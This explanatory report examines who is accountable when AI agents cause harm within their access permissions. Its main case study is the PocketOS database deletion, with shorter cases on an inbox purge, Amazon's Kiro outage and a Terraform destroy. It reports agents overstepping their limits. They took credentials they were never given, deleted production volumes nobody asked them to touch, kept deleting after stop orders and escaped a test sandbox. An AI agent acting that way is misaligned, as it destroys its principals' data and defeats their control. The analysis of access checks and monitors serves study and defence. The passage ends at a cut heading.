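# Accountability for harm done by AI agents acting within their permissions

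## What counts as a permitted action, and who the parties are

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses which tools to call and acts on the results. Businesses and private users give agents access to servers, mailboxes, cloud accounts and payment systems, and some agents have done serious damage by deleting databases, emptying inboxes or sending the wrong amount of money. In many of these incidents, the agent used access it had for a task somebody had given it, and no hacking was involved. Accountability for such harm means working out what happened, who should have prevented it and who bears the loss. The answers depend a good deal on what people mean by a "permitted" action.

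In an invented case, a small firm's server is running out of disk space, and an employee tells a coding agent to free 40 gigabytes. The agent lists the largest folders, finds one called "old_exports" that no program has opened for months, and deletes it, destroying the only copy of the payroll. The agent's account has the right to delete files there, and nobody has told the agent to leave that folder alone.

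### The agent and the four parties

A tool is a function that the agent can call, such as a shell command, a payment or a database query. To use most tools, the agent needs a credential, which is a key, password or account that the other system accepts. The credential's scope is the set of operations it allows and resources it gives access to. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), separates an agent's action-space (what it may do, given its tools and access) from its autonomy (how far it decides for itself when and how to act). The payroll agent had a large action-space and a lot of autonomy. With the same autonomy but an account limited to temporary files, it could not have accessed the folder.

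Four parties are involved besides the agent itself. The model developer trains the language model. The agent maker builds the product in which the model calls tools. The service provider runs the system that the agent acts on, such as a cloud host. The deployer is the person or organisation that puts the agent to work and gives it access, here the firm with the full disk.

Other sources list slightly different parties. IMDA adds tooling providers and end users, and *Agents of Chaos* (2026) lists the owner, the user who triggered the action, the deploying organisation, the framework developers and the model provider as candidates for responsibility, without choosing among them. Of the added distinctions, the one between deployer and user matters most in practice, because the company that grants the access and the employee who types the request may know quite different things about what is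 on the disk.

One company can fill several roles. Anthropic trains the Claude models and also makes Claude Code, the coding agent that removed the live systems of DataTalks.Club, an online data-science community. Usually, though, the company that makes the agent relies on another company's model. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents and found that only the frontier AI companies and Chinese developers run their own models. Most of the others depend on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. In the deletion of PocketOS's production database, four different companies filled the four roles.

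Dividing the roles among several parties also divides knowledge of the agent. HubSpot, which makes business software, sells a builder called Breeze that customers use to set up their own agents. Staufer and colleagues describe the result as a "joint product" of the platform and the business user. HubSpot cannot anticipate every setting in which a customer will run the agent, and the customer cannot inspect the underlying model, so each can sincerely blame the part it cannot see.

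### Three senses of "permitted"

An action is technically permitted if the access controls in force at the time allowed it. It is instructed if it falls within the user's or deployer's instructions to the agent, including any prohibitions. It is intended if the deployer would have endorsed it knowing the consequence. Deleting the payroll folder is technically permitted and instructed, but not intended.

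| Case | Technically permitted | Instructed | Intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent told to free disk space deletes the only copy of the payroll | Yes | Yes | No |
| An email assistant told only to suggest deletions starts deleting | Yes | No | No |
| Test agents escape their sandbox and enter another company's systems | No | No | No |

The email assistant was OpenClaw, an agent that Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, ran on a computer in her home and connected to her mailbox. By her account, reproduced in Willison (2026), she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and told it to do nothing until she said so. The set-up had worked for weeks on a test inbox (Goldman, 2026). Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software shortens the earlier conversation to fit the model's limits, and her instruction was lost. She told the agent to stop three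 times in three minutes from her phone, but it kept deleting emails until she reached the computer.

Every deletion was within the access she had granted. An instruction still counts when the software no longer retains it, because what counts as instructed depends on what the person said. In any case, the orders to stop came after the compaction. The case in which a Replit coding agent deleted a production database during a code freeze the user had declared belongs in the same row.

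The sandbox case is also real. In July 2026, OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests on agents in environments it had meant to isolate. According to *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a project that rebuilds reported agent failures offline, about 700 of those agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Such break-ins and escapes are outside this report's subject because the access controls failed. In the other two rows, the controls worked as someone had configured them.

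Wang and colleagues found no attacker in 62 of the 72 incidents that had caused harm in actual use. Most of the 72 seem to belong in the upper rows, though an incident without an attacker can fall outside them (nobody directed the agents that entered Hugging Face). The two most common causes were a wrong target, with 23 incidents, and unchecked authority, with 21. Unchecked authority means a high-impact action for which a human process would have required a confirmation, a limit or a narrower scope. Only 7 incidents were caused by an agent breaking an explicit rule. These counts are rough, because language models assigned the labels, with one cause per incident, and a second labelling by another model agreed on the cause in 55 of the 72. Still, the two most common causes account for 44 incidents against 7 for rule-breaking, which suggests that cases like the payroll one are much more common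 than cases of disobedience.

*When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) attributes the gap between instruction and intention to a mismatch of levels. People authorise a task, software checks single operations, and the damage appears in the outcome. A log may show 47 approvals but not the outcome they were leading to. Huang takes a test from a Google DeepMind proposal, under which, if nobody can formally specify an instruction's expected outcome, the instruction has granted a licence rather than defined a task.

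The payroll case fits that test poorly. A script can verify the outcome "forty gigabytes free", and the agent achieved it. But the instruction did not include a list of everything that must still be true afterwards, and nobody writes that list in full, for people or for agents.

### Disputes over which sense counts

Many disputes about agent incidents are about which of these senses matters. In December 2025 AWS Cost Explorer, which Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending, went down in one region. The Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, had caused a 13-hour outage by choosing to delete and recreate the environment. Amazon had told the newspaper that the event was "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". It later responded that the cause was "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and that any developer tool or manual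 action could have led to the same result. Gizmodo conceded that a person could have made the same mistake but pointed out that no person had made it in this case.

Amazon and its critics could agree on nearly all the facts. The engineer's role allowed the deletion, and nobody at Amazon wanted it. Amazon blames the role's overly broad permissions, while its critics blame the agent's choice of remedy. Both errors could have occurred. But Amazon made the agent, deployed it and provided the service, so it had a product to defend as well as a configuration to explain. The only safeguard named in its statement, mandatory peer review for production access, addresses the permissions.

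More careful documents also blur what counts as permitted. IMDA uses "unauthorised actions" for actions outside an agent's permitted scope or authority, and its example is an agent that skips a human approval required by company policy. An agent can do that while passing every access check. Singapore has since updated the framework, adding more on human accountability and technical controls, according to MLex's *Singapore unveils updated agentic AI governance framework at ATxSummit*. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, uses the user's intention as its standard. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention, and scores how far beyond the intended scope each agent knowingly went. The payroll deletion would not be listed, because the agent would have to have exceeded that scope knowingly.

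The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit thinks the question under agency law, the rules for people who act on behalf of others, is likely to be whether the person or company deploying the agent authorised its conduct. This is close to the "instructed" sense of permission, though people could argue about what the instructions implied. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking statute, is closer to the technical sense. Ropes & Gray (2026) notes that a person does not exceed authorised access merely by using permitted access for an improper purpose.

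*Acting with AI* (2026), a proposal for liability rules, argues that the setting "send replies autonomously" does not permit an agent to invent and send defamatory claims about someone. On this view, the design is defective unless the system gave specific warnings, narrowed its permissions or checked back with the user before doing so. A single permissions prompt at set-up does little once an agent has been acting on its own for weeks. The proposal seems right for defamation, since almost any user would object to it. It helps less with the payroll folder, because the agent would first have had to recognise that its permission had a limit there.

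Two parties may also disagree about whose permission counts. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser whose assistant can shop on Amazon inside the customer's own account. Customers had agreed to this, but Amazon had not. In March 2026, a district court found that Amazon was likely to win under the anti-hacking statute regardless of the customers' permission. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, vacated the resulting injunction on August 4. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court held that the customer, not Perplexity, had "accessed" Amazon's computers with the assistant's help. The court left open claims in contract and tort (the law of civil wrongs), so Amazon's terms of service may still forbid conduct that the anti-hacking statute does not cover.

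### Cause, fault, accountability and liability

The payroll records were lost because the agent ran a delete command, because people habitually kept only one copy in a badly named folder, and because the agent had been given an account that could delete it. If any one of these had been absent, the records would have survived. Causes in this sense are easy to find, and most accidents have several.

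Fault is narrower, because a person or company is at fault only if it took less care than others could reasonably expect. The firm probably was at fault, since it had no backup. Whether the agent maker was at fault depends on details missing from the story, such as whether the product had a confirmation step for deletions and whether the firm had switched it off.

Accountability is the duty to explain what happened and accept the consequences, and someone can be accountable without having done anything wrong. IMDA places it on the organisations that deploy agents and the people who oversee them, however many suppliers are involved. Liability is the legal duty to pay for a loss. It needs a legal ground, which may or may not include fault. Product liability, for example, can arise from a defect without proof of carelessness, and *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*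 (2025) notes that some legal scholars treat AI systems as products.

These four things do not always occur together. Suppose the firm also neglected to read the agent's logs, but would only have read them the next morning, after the harm was done. That neglect is a fault, but it did not cause the loss. English law generally allows damages for a loss only if a breach of duty or contract caused it, according to the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge (2025). The agent, by contrast, is plainly a cause of the loss, but Frankfurt Kurnit expects courts not to treat an AI system as a legal person that can bear liability, so any compensation has to come from one of the parties around it.

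These ideas are easy to confuse. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets out to trace only causal responsibility, leaving aside which outcomes are good or bad, but it ends by assigning duties. It gives the agent, meaning the software that coordinates model and tools, the "ultimate responsibility" to shield the user from harm and clean up after third parties, and it gives the user the "final responsibility" for using the whole chain. These duties may be sensible, but a diagram of who sent what to whom cannot establish them.

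### Harm to the deployer and harm to others

The payroll firm injured itself, in a way, with a tool it had chosen. Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Owner-Harm*, argue that safety tests have neglected this kind of damage because they mostly picture an agent helping a criminal against somebody else. They define the owner as the entity that deploys the agent, grants it access to resources and bears accountability for its actions. If $s_0$ is the state of the world before the agent acts, $s'$ the state afterwards and $U_O$ the value that the owner $O$ places on each, then a sequence of actions causes owner-harm when

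$$U_O(s') < U_O(s_0)$$

and at least one action in the sequence was a cause, near or remote, of the change. The harm is direct if the agent is the proximate cause, and indirect if an adversary manipulated the agent into it. The payroll deletion is direct owner-harm. It also matches one of their eight categories, asset destruction, almost exactly: their illustration is a coding agent that wipes production directories after receiving broad file access and an ambiguous request to clean up.

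The formula does not include fault or permission, so it can help sort incidents but not settle them. It also compares the situation after the action with the situation before it, when the natural comparison is with what would have happened otherwise. By this test, an agent that sells shares at a small loss to avoid a large one has harmed its owner. The definition of "owner" also makes the deployer accountable from the outset, which a deployer in dispute with the maker of its agent will contest.

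Whether the harmed party is the owner or an outsider affects who can claim against whom. A deployer that has lost its own data will seek compensation from its suppliers, which include the agent maker, the service provider and perhaps the model developer. It usually has a contract with at least some of them, so the claim starts with the contract terms. The deployer's own conduct is also in question from the start, because it granted the agent its permissions.

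An injured outsider typically has no contract with anyone in the chain and had no part in setting up the agent. Stanford HAI, a research institute, gives the example of a personal agent that overhears its owner complaining about a coworker and posts damaging lies about the coworker online. The coworker might seek damages from the owner, who authorised the agent to post, and the owner might then seek compensation from the manufacturer.

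One deletion can produce both kinds of claim. If the payroll firm cannot pay its staff on Friday, the employees also lose out, and the firm still owes them their wages no matter who was at fault for the missing folder. The employees' loss then becomes a cost to the firm as deployer, which it may try to recover from a supplier.

*Who Owns This Agent* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes people harmed by an agent who, unlike employees, don't know whom to ask about it. In one example, a company tells an agent to reduce cancellations, and the agent finds that guilt-laden messages work and escalates until it is harassing a customer. In another, a badly configured price-monitoring agent floods another firm's servers with requests. That firm has the traffic in its logs but can't link it to an account, while the company hosting the model has the account but can't see the damage. Hugging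 Face was in this position in July 2026. It had detected and contained the intrusion, but the traffic gave it no standard way to identify the source, and it learned that the source was OpenAI only when the two companies' separate investigations came together.

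## A case with four parties: the PocketOS database deletion

On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted PocketOS's production database. PocketOS, the deployer, sells software that car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, and the database was on Railway, a cloud host. The agent was easy to identify, but each of the four companies could point to something that another had done or failed to do.

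Most of the public evidence comes from two interested parties. Jer Crane, PocketOS's founder, posted his account the next day, while he still believed months of data were gone. Mahmoud Abdelwahab wrote Railway's account a few days later, after the company had recovered the data. The two agree on the sequence of events but disagree about tokens and backups.

### From a staging task to a missing database

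The agent was working in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes before they reach customers. According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, it ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a Railway volume, the storage that holds a service's data. Nobody had asked for a deletion. The agent needed an API token, a string of characters that a program uses in place of a password, to delete the volume, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task.

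Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains, but it turned out to work for every operation in Railway's API, the interface through which programs control a Railway account. One of those operations was volumeDelete. The agent sent a single request with the token, the operation and the volume's identifier. Railway's server accepted the token and deleted the volume, which held the production database. There was no confirmation step, and Crane says the deletion took nine seconds. The backups in PocketOS's Railway account disappeared too, and the newest copy the company could still use was three months old.

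On Saturday morning, people arrived at rental counters to collect cars, and the firms had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database, although the payment company Stripe was still billing them.

The deletion was technically permitted. Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the API treated the authenticated request like one from a deployment script. But nobody instructed or intended the deletion, which puts it in the same category as the email assistant that emptied Summer Yue's inbox. Yue had deliberately connected her mailbox to the agent, though, whereas Crane never gave his agent the domain token. Railway's access check could not account for this difference because this kind of token works for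 whoever presents it.

### What Railway recovered, and from where

More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible. On 27 April, Crane announced that the recovery had succeeded. Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data back, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the restoration as apparently complete. PC Gamer's *Here we go again* mentions only "a more recent backup", so data added between that backup and the deletion could still be missing. Neither Railway nor PocketOS seems to have published a comparison of the data before the deletion and after the recovery.

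The incident monitor of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, describes the harm differently. Its *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated summary dated 27 April, lists "significant data loss" and a 30-hour outage. The data loss was significant when Crane wrote his post, before the recovery. The outage figure probably comes from the post's subtitle, which mentions a 30-hour timeline, but Crane wrote in the same post that his customers were already operating again from the old backup, with large gaps. PocketOS most likely had about three days of serious disruption and permanently lost little or no data.

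The accounts also differ on where the backups were. Crane complained that Railway kept them in the same volume as the data. Railway's own documentation, *Backups*, supports him with the warning "Wiping a volume deletes all backups." Abdelwahab describes a second set, "disaster backups", which Railway keeps off-site even for customers who have not configured backups. He says the deletion also removed the entries for the ordinary backups, so they looked unavailable in the dashboard.

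Both can be right if the backups that customers can see were deleted with the volume and the off-site ones survived. But customers could hardly have counted on the off-site copies. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a customer deleted the wrong volume with the same API operation. Posting as antjanlaban (2026) in *Postgres volume lost*, the customer asked whether Railway had any copy, even one from its own infrastructure. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and did not mention disaster backups. Perhaps none existed for that volume, or Railway did not normally use them to reverse a customer's mistake.

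### PocketOS and the critics who blamed its founder

PocketOS had left a powerful token where a coding agent could read it, and it had no recent copy of its data outside Railway. The danger of having no outside copy was easier to foresee. In *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*, a thread on Railway's forum, another customer, tlonny, had already asked how to keep backups from being deleted along with a volume, and the advice was to store one somewhere else. Crane defends himself on the token by saying that Railway never warned him what it could do, and that he would not have stored it had he known.

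Many readers were unimpressed. The blog post *AI didn't delete your database, you did* argues that people cannot blame a tool for their own mistakes, and that Crane's account lacked accountability. Its author recalls accidentally deleting the main branch of a company's code in 2010. A colleague reversed the deletion, and the author's next task was to automate the process so that the mistake could not happen again. The story supports the post's point about owning a mistake, but it also shows how much depends on the system around the person, because the employer was able to undo the error and then changed the procedure that had made it easy to make.

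The same post asks why anyone would have an API operation that deletes a whole production database. A reader pointed out in the comments that the operation was Railway's and that PocketOS was only a customer. Another replied that Railway's documentation made clear how limited its backups were, and that keeping several independent copies is decades-old advice. This seems to be the strongest criticism of PocketOS, because it applies however the data was deleted.

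Crane accepted part of the blame. "Our mistake was having a production key on our computer," he told a critic, in a reply that PC Gamer reproduces. He compared the missing safeguards to airbags that a driver has paid for but that turn out not to exist. The comparison fits Cursor, which had advertised protection against destructive actions, better than Railway, whose documentation described the main weakness of its backups. He also wrote that PocketOS had contacted lawyers.

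### Cursor and Anthropic

Crane quotes Cursor's documentation as describing guardrails that can stop commands that might alter or destroy production environments. It is unclear why they did not stop this one. Crane does not say whether a person approved the command or whether PocketOS had set Cursor to run commands without confirmation. If PocketOS had turned confirmation off, its complaint against Cursor is much weaker.

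The command was also hard to recognise as dangerous. The agent used curl, a common program for sending web requests. Every request to Railway's API goes to the same address, so only the text inside the request distinguishes changing a domain from deleting a database. A filter for well-known destructive commands would miss this one. Cursor could still have required approval before the agent used a credential from an unrelated file, or before it sent any request that changes an outside system.

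Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its February safety report on Claude Opus 4.6, had already described similar behaviour during internal use. In one case the model could not log in to GitHub, a site for sharing code, to complete a task. Instead of asking the user to log in, it searched for an access token, found one that it knew belonged to somebody else, and used it. In another case it found a token for the messaging service Slack on the machine and used curl to post a message from its user's account. The PocketOS agent did much the same when it ran into a credential problem, searched for a token, found one and ran a curl command.

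The results on destructive actions were more reassuring. Anthropic ran the model through more than a hundred realistic coding scenarios, some of which involved risky operations such as deleting data volumes. It found Opus 4.6 more consistently cautious than Opus 4.5, which also served as the grader. A model that is more cautious on average can still occasionally cause a disaster, though, and Anthropic concluded that none of the problems was serious enough to affect the release. It could have trained the model further against taking credentials it had not been given. Cursor was selling access to the model, so it had more reason than a small software firm to read the roughly 200-page report and build its product around the findings.

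Crane presented the incident as a failure of Cursor, Railway and the backup design, and deliberately left the model developer's responsibility for a later post. When Tom's Hardware covered the recovery, it had seen no statement from Cursor, which supplied the agent, or Anthropic, which supplied the model, and no later one has come to light. The public record therefore contains detailed arguments from only the deployer and the service provider.

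### Railway

In Railway's first public response, its chief executive, Jake Cooper, told Crane that the deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible". But less than two weeks earlier, a Railway employee had explained to antjanlaban that it was possible, because the dashboard held deleted volumes for 48 hours but the API bypassed that safeguard. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API*, as it stood on 14 April, also warned that the operation would permanently delete the volume and all its data.

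Railway also described the culprit as a "rogue customer AI" with a fully permissioned token. This is accurate about the token, but it attributes both the agent and the permission to the customer. Abdelwahab blames the agent for treating deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing something unrelated, but he also concedes that the API offered no way to undo a deletion and that Railway had made it too easy to create an overly broad token. He calls the deletion route "legacy", although ten days before the incident Railway's API guide presented it as the way to delete a volume.

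Crane claimed that Railway did not let customers restrict tokens by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab answered that narrower tokens did exist and that this one had the broadest access, to the whole account. Railway's current documentation, *Public API*, supports him on environments and resources, since a project token works only within one environment of one project. However, none of the three token types in the dashboard is limited to a particular kind of action, which supports Crane's claim about operations. A token limited to staging could not have deleted the production volume. But Crane wanted to manage domains for live services, and a token with access to production might also have been able to delete the volume.

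Abdelwahab would prefer agents to use the interfaces Railway designed for them, which have predefined tools and short-lived credentials. He says Railway's built-in agent stages every destructive operation for the user to review. But around March 2026, a customer posting as johanstivenrengifo had reported in *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent* that this agent deleted a database volume after being asked to analyse a connection error. Nobody has confirmed the report, and the customer may have approved the change without understanding it. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a purpose-built interface would have prevented the PocketOS deletion.

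### The agent's "confession"

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the database. The agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had "violated every principle" it was given. Crane presented this reply as the agent "on the record, in writing", and the press quoted it widely.

The agent's explanation is weak evidence of why it acted. A language model writes by continuing the text in its context. By then that text included the command that deleted the database, the project's rules and a question from an angry user, so an apologetic explanation was a natural continuation. Someone who had never seen the agent work could have written much the same explanation from the same record. *AI didn't delete your database, you did* says that AI is "not equipped to explain why it did what it did". The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted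 our production database"* likewise advised readers to be skeptical of details from the chatbot.

The agent also admitted too much in its confession. The one safety rule it quoted at length forbids destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, and deleting a Railway volume is not a git command. The agent argued that deleting a volume is far worse, which is true, but the rule still did not literally cover the case. PC Gamer went further and concluded that the AI knew it was breaking its guidelines and pressed ahead anyway. In the confession, however, the agent said it had guessed wrongly about what the deletion would affect, and recognising a rule afterwards does not show that the agent took it into account beforehand.

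Other evidence confirms some of the confession's claims. The command exists, and Crane confirms that nobody requested a deletion. The agent's log from before the call would help check the rest, because it would show which files the agent opened, whether it looked up the volume, and any reasoning it wrote down at the time. Crane published the command and the confession without that log.

### What Railway changed

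Railway already had the most important remedy, but not for deletions through its API. In August 2025, Railway's *Changelog #0252* (2025) introduced a 48-hour period in which customers could restore a deleted volume. A week after the PocketOS incident, Railway's *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026) announced the same delay for deletions through the API. Abdelwahab adds that Railway now delays the deletion of backups too. Crane had alerted Railway within ten minutes, so with this delay in force he could probably have restored the database the same afternoon. On 15 May Railway also released point-in-time recovery for Postgres databases, which lets customers return their data to an earlier moment.

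The delay applies to deleting a volume but not to wiping it, which erases the data and leaves the volume in place. Railway staff explained this in May to a customer who had accidentally replaced a production volume (muckenhammer-create, 2026, *Production Data Loss*). In August, Railway was still telling Postgres users that its volume backups protect against mistakes in the data but not against deletion of the volume, and that they should export separate copies to guard against deletion.

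Work on tokens has moved more slowly. Abdelwahab promised to revisit how customers choose a token's scope. In November, Railway let administrators see and revoke every workspace token (*Changelog #0315*, 2026); previously, only a token's creator could see it. This would not have helped PocketOS, because its token belonged to an account rather than a workspace and its founder had created it himself. As of December 2026, an account token made for managing domains can still delete a production volume, though the customer now has two days to recover it.

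### The conditions for the loss

*From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), a paper on AI-related insurance losses, identifies two layers of failure in this case: the agent could access a token with broad permissions, and a single call could delete both the data and its backups. The loss depended on these and other conditions. If any one of them had been different, PocketOS would probably have kept its data or recovered it much sooner, but they were not necessarily equally important.

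- PocketOS kept a token with access to production in a file that the agent could read.
- The token could delete volumes, although Crane wanted it only for domains.
- The agent responded to a credential mismatch by taking another credential and deleting a volume, when it could have asked.
- The volume it deleted held production data, although the task was in staging.
- Neither Cursor's guardrails nor a person stopped the command.
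- Railway's API carried out the deletion at once, without a confirmation or the delay that the dashboard had.
- The backups that PocketOS could see became unavailable together with the volume.
- PocketOS had no recent copy of its own anywhere else.
- Railway needed until about 27 April to restore the data from what it still held.

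## Why access checks pass harmful actions

Railway's access check worked correctly when it let the agent delete PocketOS's volume. An access check decides only whether a given identity may perform a given operation on a given resource, so it can allow an action that ruins the business that granted the permission.

### What a check decides and what it leaves out

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) calls the identity that is granted permissions a principal, and describes it as the "unit of accountability" in a computer system. A system can keep an access control list, which names the principals that may use each object, or issue capabilities, which are unforgeable tickets that let the holder use a particular object. Railway's token worked much like a capability, except that it gave access to a whole account instead of one object. The idea of a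 principal fits agents badly because a coding agent usually runs under its user's account, so the server's log lists the user as the principal behind commands the user never typed.

Much of what makes an action harmful doesn't affect whether an access check allows it. Crane had created his token to manage domains, but Railway's server had no record of that purpose. The state of the system usually doesn't affect the result either. The payroll agent's command would have been harmless if a second copy of the folder had existed, but the file system would have allowed it with or without that copy. The result of an ordinary check also doesn't depend on the action's consequences, such as staff going unpaid on Friday, or on what the same agent did in the previous hour.

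The standard advice is least privilege, the design principle that every program and user should have only the access the job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend it mainly to limit the damage from accidents and errors, so it applies to agents even when there is no attacker.

Least privilege helps less when the job itself requires a dangerous permission, as when an agent that issues refunds must be able to move money. The principle also assumes that somebody knows in advance which access the job requires, but people often use an agent because they don't want to work that out. The employee with the full disk did not know which folders were safe to delete. Operating system permissions are also coarse, so a policy written in them often only approximates what its author wants, as Schneider points out in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000). For example, ordinary file permissions can express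 "may delete files in this folder" but not "may delete files that also exist somewhere else".

### The confused deputy

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes an early case of a program doing harm with its own valid permission. In the 1970s, Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, had a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics. The same directory held the company's billing file. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the billing information was lost.

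Hardy argues that the code that wrote the output was not to blame, because it had been correct until somebody gave the compiler its extra permission. He attributes the problem to the compiler holding authority from two sources, its user and its own licence, with no way to specify which to use for a particular file. His remedy was for the user to pass the compiler a capability, a ticket granting access to the output file, instead of the file's name. A user with no right to the billing file would have no ticket for it to pass. Adding conditions to the access rules had worked poorly. Each new exception opened a security hole and each new restriction broke a legitimate program, and the rule for opening a file eventually needed fourteen logical operators.

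A coding agent is in a similar position, with authority from the user's request and more from whatever credentials are on the machine. The PocketOS agent used a credential it found on the machine to carry out the user's task. But unlike Tymshare's compiler, which wrote to a file the user had named, it deleted a volume nobody had named. Hardy thought that finding the compiler's flaw in advance would have meant examining every situation in which it wrote a file. That is tedious but possible for a compiler, but it can't be done for an agent that writes its commands as it goes, because nobody can list the situations in advance.

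Capabilities would still help, but not if the agent can read a file containing a credential that grants broader access, or if it picks the wrong object among those it is allowed to use.

### Permitted steps and harmful sequences

Let $P$ be the set of actions that the access controls permit. An agent starts from a state of the world $s_0$ and takes the actions $a_1, \dots, a_n$. Write $h$ for the resulting harm, which depends on the starting state and on the whole sequence. Then both of these can be true at once:

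$$a_i \in P \ \text{ for every } i, \qquad h(s_0;\, a_1, \dots, a_n) > 0$$

Permitted actions can cause harm when done in the wrong order. A migration copies a database and then deletes the original, but if an agent with permission to do both deletes the original first, there is nothing left to copy. The starting state also matters, and if it is bad enough, a single permitted action can cause harm. In the PocketOS case, the deletion itself took one action.

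Suppose a shop lets its AI support agent refund up to $50 per order without approval. One morning the tracking system fails, and the agent treats 300 parcels as lost and refunds $49 for each. Every refund is under the limit, so the agent breaks no rule and every check passes, but the shop has paid out $14,700 (300 × $49) that it did not owe.

A program that tracks earlier refunds could enforce a daily limit of, say, $1,000. It would stop the agent after twenty refunds, which come to $980, because the twenty-first would bring the total to $1,029. It would stop the agent at the same point if all 300 parcels really had gone missing and the customers were owed their money, because the running total would be the same.

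Schneider worked out in general which rules such a monitor can enforce. His monitor sees each step a program is about to take, remembers the earlier ones and can stop the program. It does not know what the program will do later or what it might have done instead. The only rules it can enforce are therefore safety properties, which forbid some identifiable bad event. If $\Gamma$ is the set of runs that obey the rule, then for every run $\sigma$ that breaks it,

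$$\sigma \notin \Gamma \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\ \forall \tau:\ \sigma[..i]\,\tau \notin \Gamma$$

Here $\sigma[..i]$ is the first $i$ steps of the run and $\tau$ is any continuation. In words, a violation must show up after finitely many steps, and no later steps can repair it.

Ordinary access control meets this condition, and so do many rules that depend on past actions. Schneider's example is a ban on sending messages after reading a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", and blocks sending in the second. A monitor can also enforce the daily refund limit by storing a total instead of the two states. Basin (2012) also classes history-based access rules as enforceable.

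Other reasonable rules fail the condition. A monitor can prevent a seller from doing anything else after taking payment, but it cannot make the seller deliver, because stopping a program never completes its work. For the same reason, it cannot guarantee that every customer owed a refund gets one. It also cannot exactly enforce a rule that a message must reveal nothing about a secret, because that depends on what the agent would have written if the secret had been different, and the monitor never observes that run. It can block all messages after the secret has been read, but this blocks harmless ones too. Some safety properties are also unenforceable, such as a rule that nobody may wait more than an hour for a service, because time keeps passing after the program stops.

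Even an enforceable rule works only if the monitor recognises every way of performing the forbidden action. Schneider warns that there may be many ways to send a message, some buried deep in the system. An agent with a shell has a great many ways to send one, as the curl command in the PocketOS case shows.

Somebody also has to write the rule in a form a program can check. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) distinguish objective rules, such as never paying a particular account, from subjective ones, such as never paying people the user dislikes. They checked recorded agent runs against objective rules and detected violations in 63.6% of the runs that contained them. Many of the misses occurred because the user's permission, or other information needed for the check, existed only as ordinary language in the conversation. When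 they changed the agents' software to record such information as structured data, the detection rate rose to 79.8%, and the false alarm rate rose from 6.7% to 7.4%.

### The wrong target: DataTalks.Club

On the night of 26 February 2026, Alexey Grigorev, the founder of DataTalks.Club, was using Claude Code to move another website to Amazon's cloud. He worked with Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud systems and records what it manages in a state file. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, posted as alexeyondata, he writes that he added the new site to the set-up that already ran his course platform, although the agent had advised him to keep it separate, because sharing would save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

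Grigorev's new computer did not have the state file, so Terraform treated the cloud as empty and began creating everything again. He noticed, stopped it and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the Terraform folder from his old computer and pointed the agent to it for comparison. When the agent unpacked the folder, the old state file, which listed the course platform, replaced the current one. The agent then proposed running "terraform destroy" as "cleaner and simpler" than deleting the duplicates one by one. Grigorev thought this was logical and let it run. The command removed the platform, including a database with two and a half years of coursework and 1,943,200 rows in one table. The automatic snapshots disappeared too. Amazon found a snapshot that he could not see and restored it 24 hours later.

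The command named no target, so what it deleted depended on the state file. Run a little earlier, it would have removed only the remaining duplicates. Fortune (2026) traces the loss to a small set-up mistake on the new laptop. That mistake explains the duplicates, but the deletion also depended on the old state file, which accurately described the production system, arriving during the clean-up.

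Withholding permission to delete would have been impractical because deleting was the task. Grigorev would have needed a credential that covered the duplicates but not the platform, and Terraform had created those duplicates by accident that evening. Separate cloud accounts would have set that boundary in advance, and he is now considering them for the new site. He calls the incident his own fault for delegating Terraform commands to the agent. He teaches Terraform, according to Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, so the problem was not a lack of knowledge about the tool.

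### The wrong amount: a $441,000 transfer

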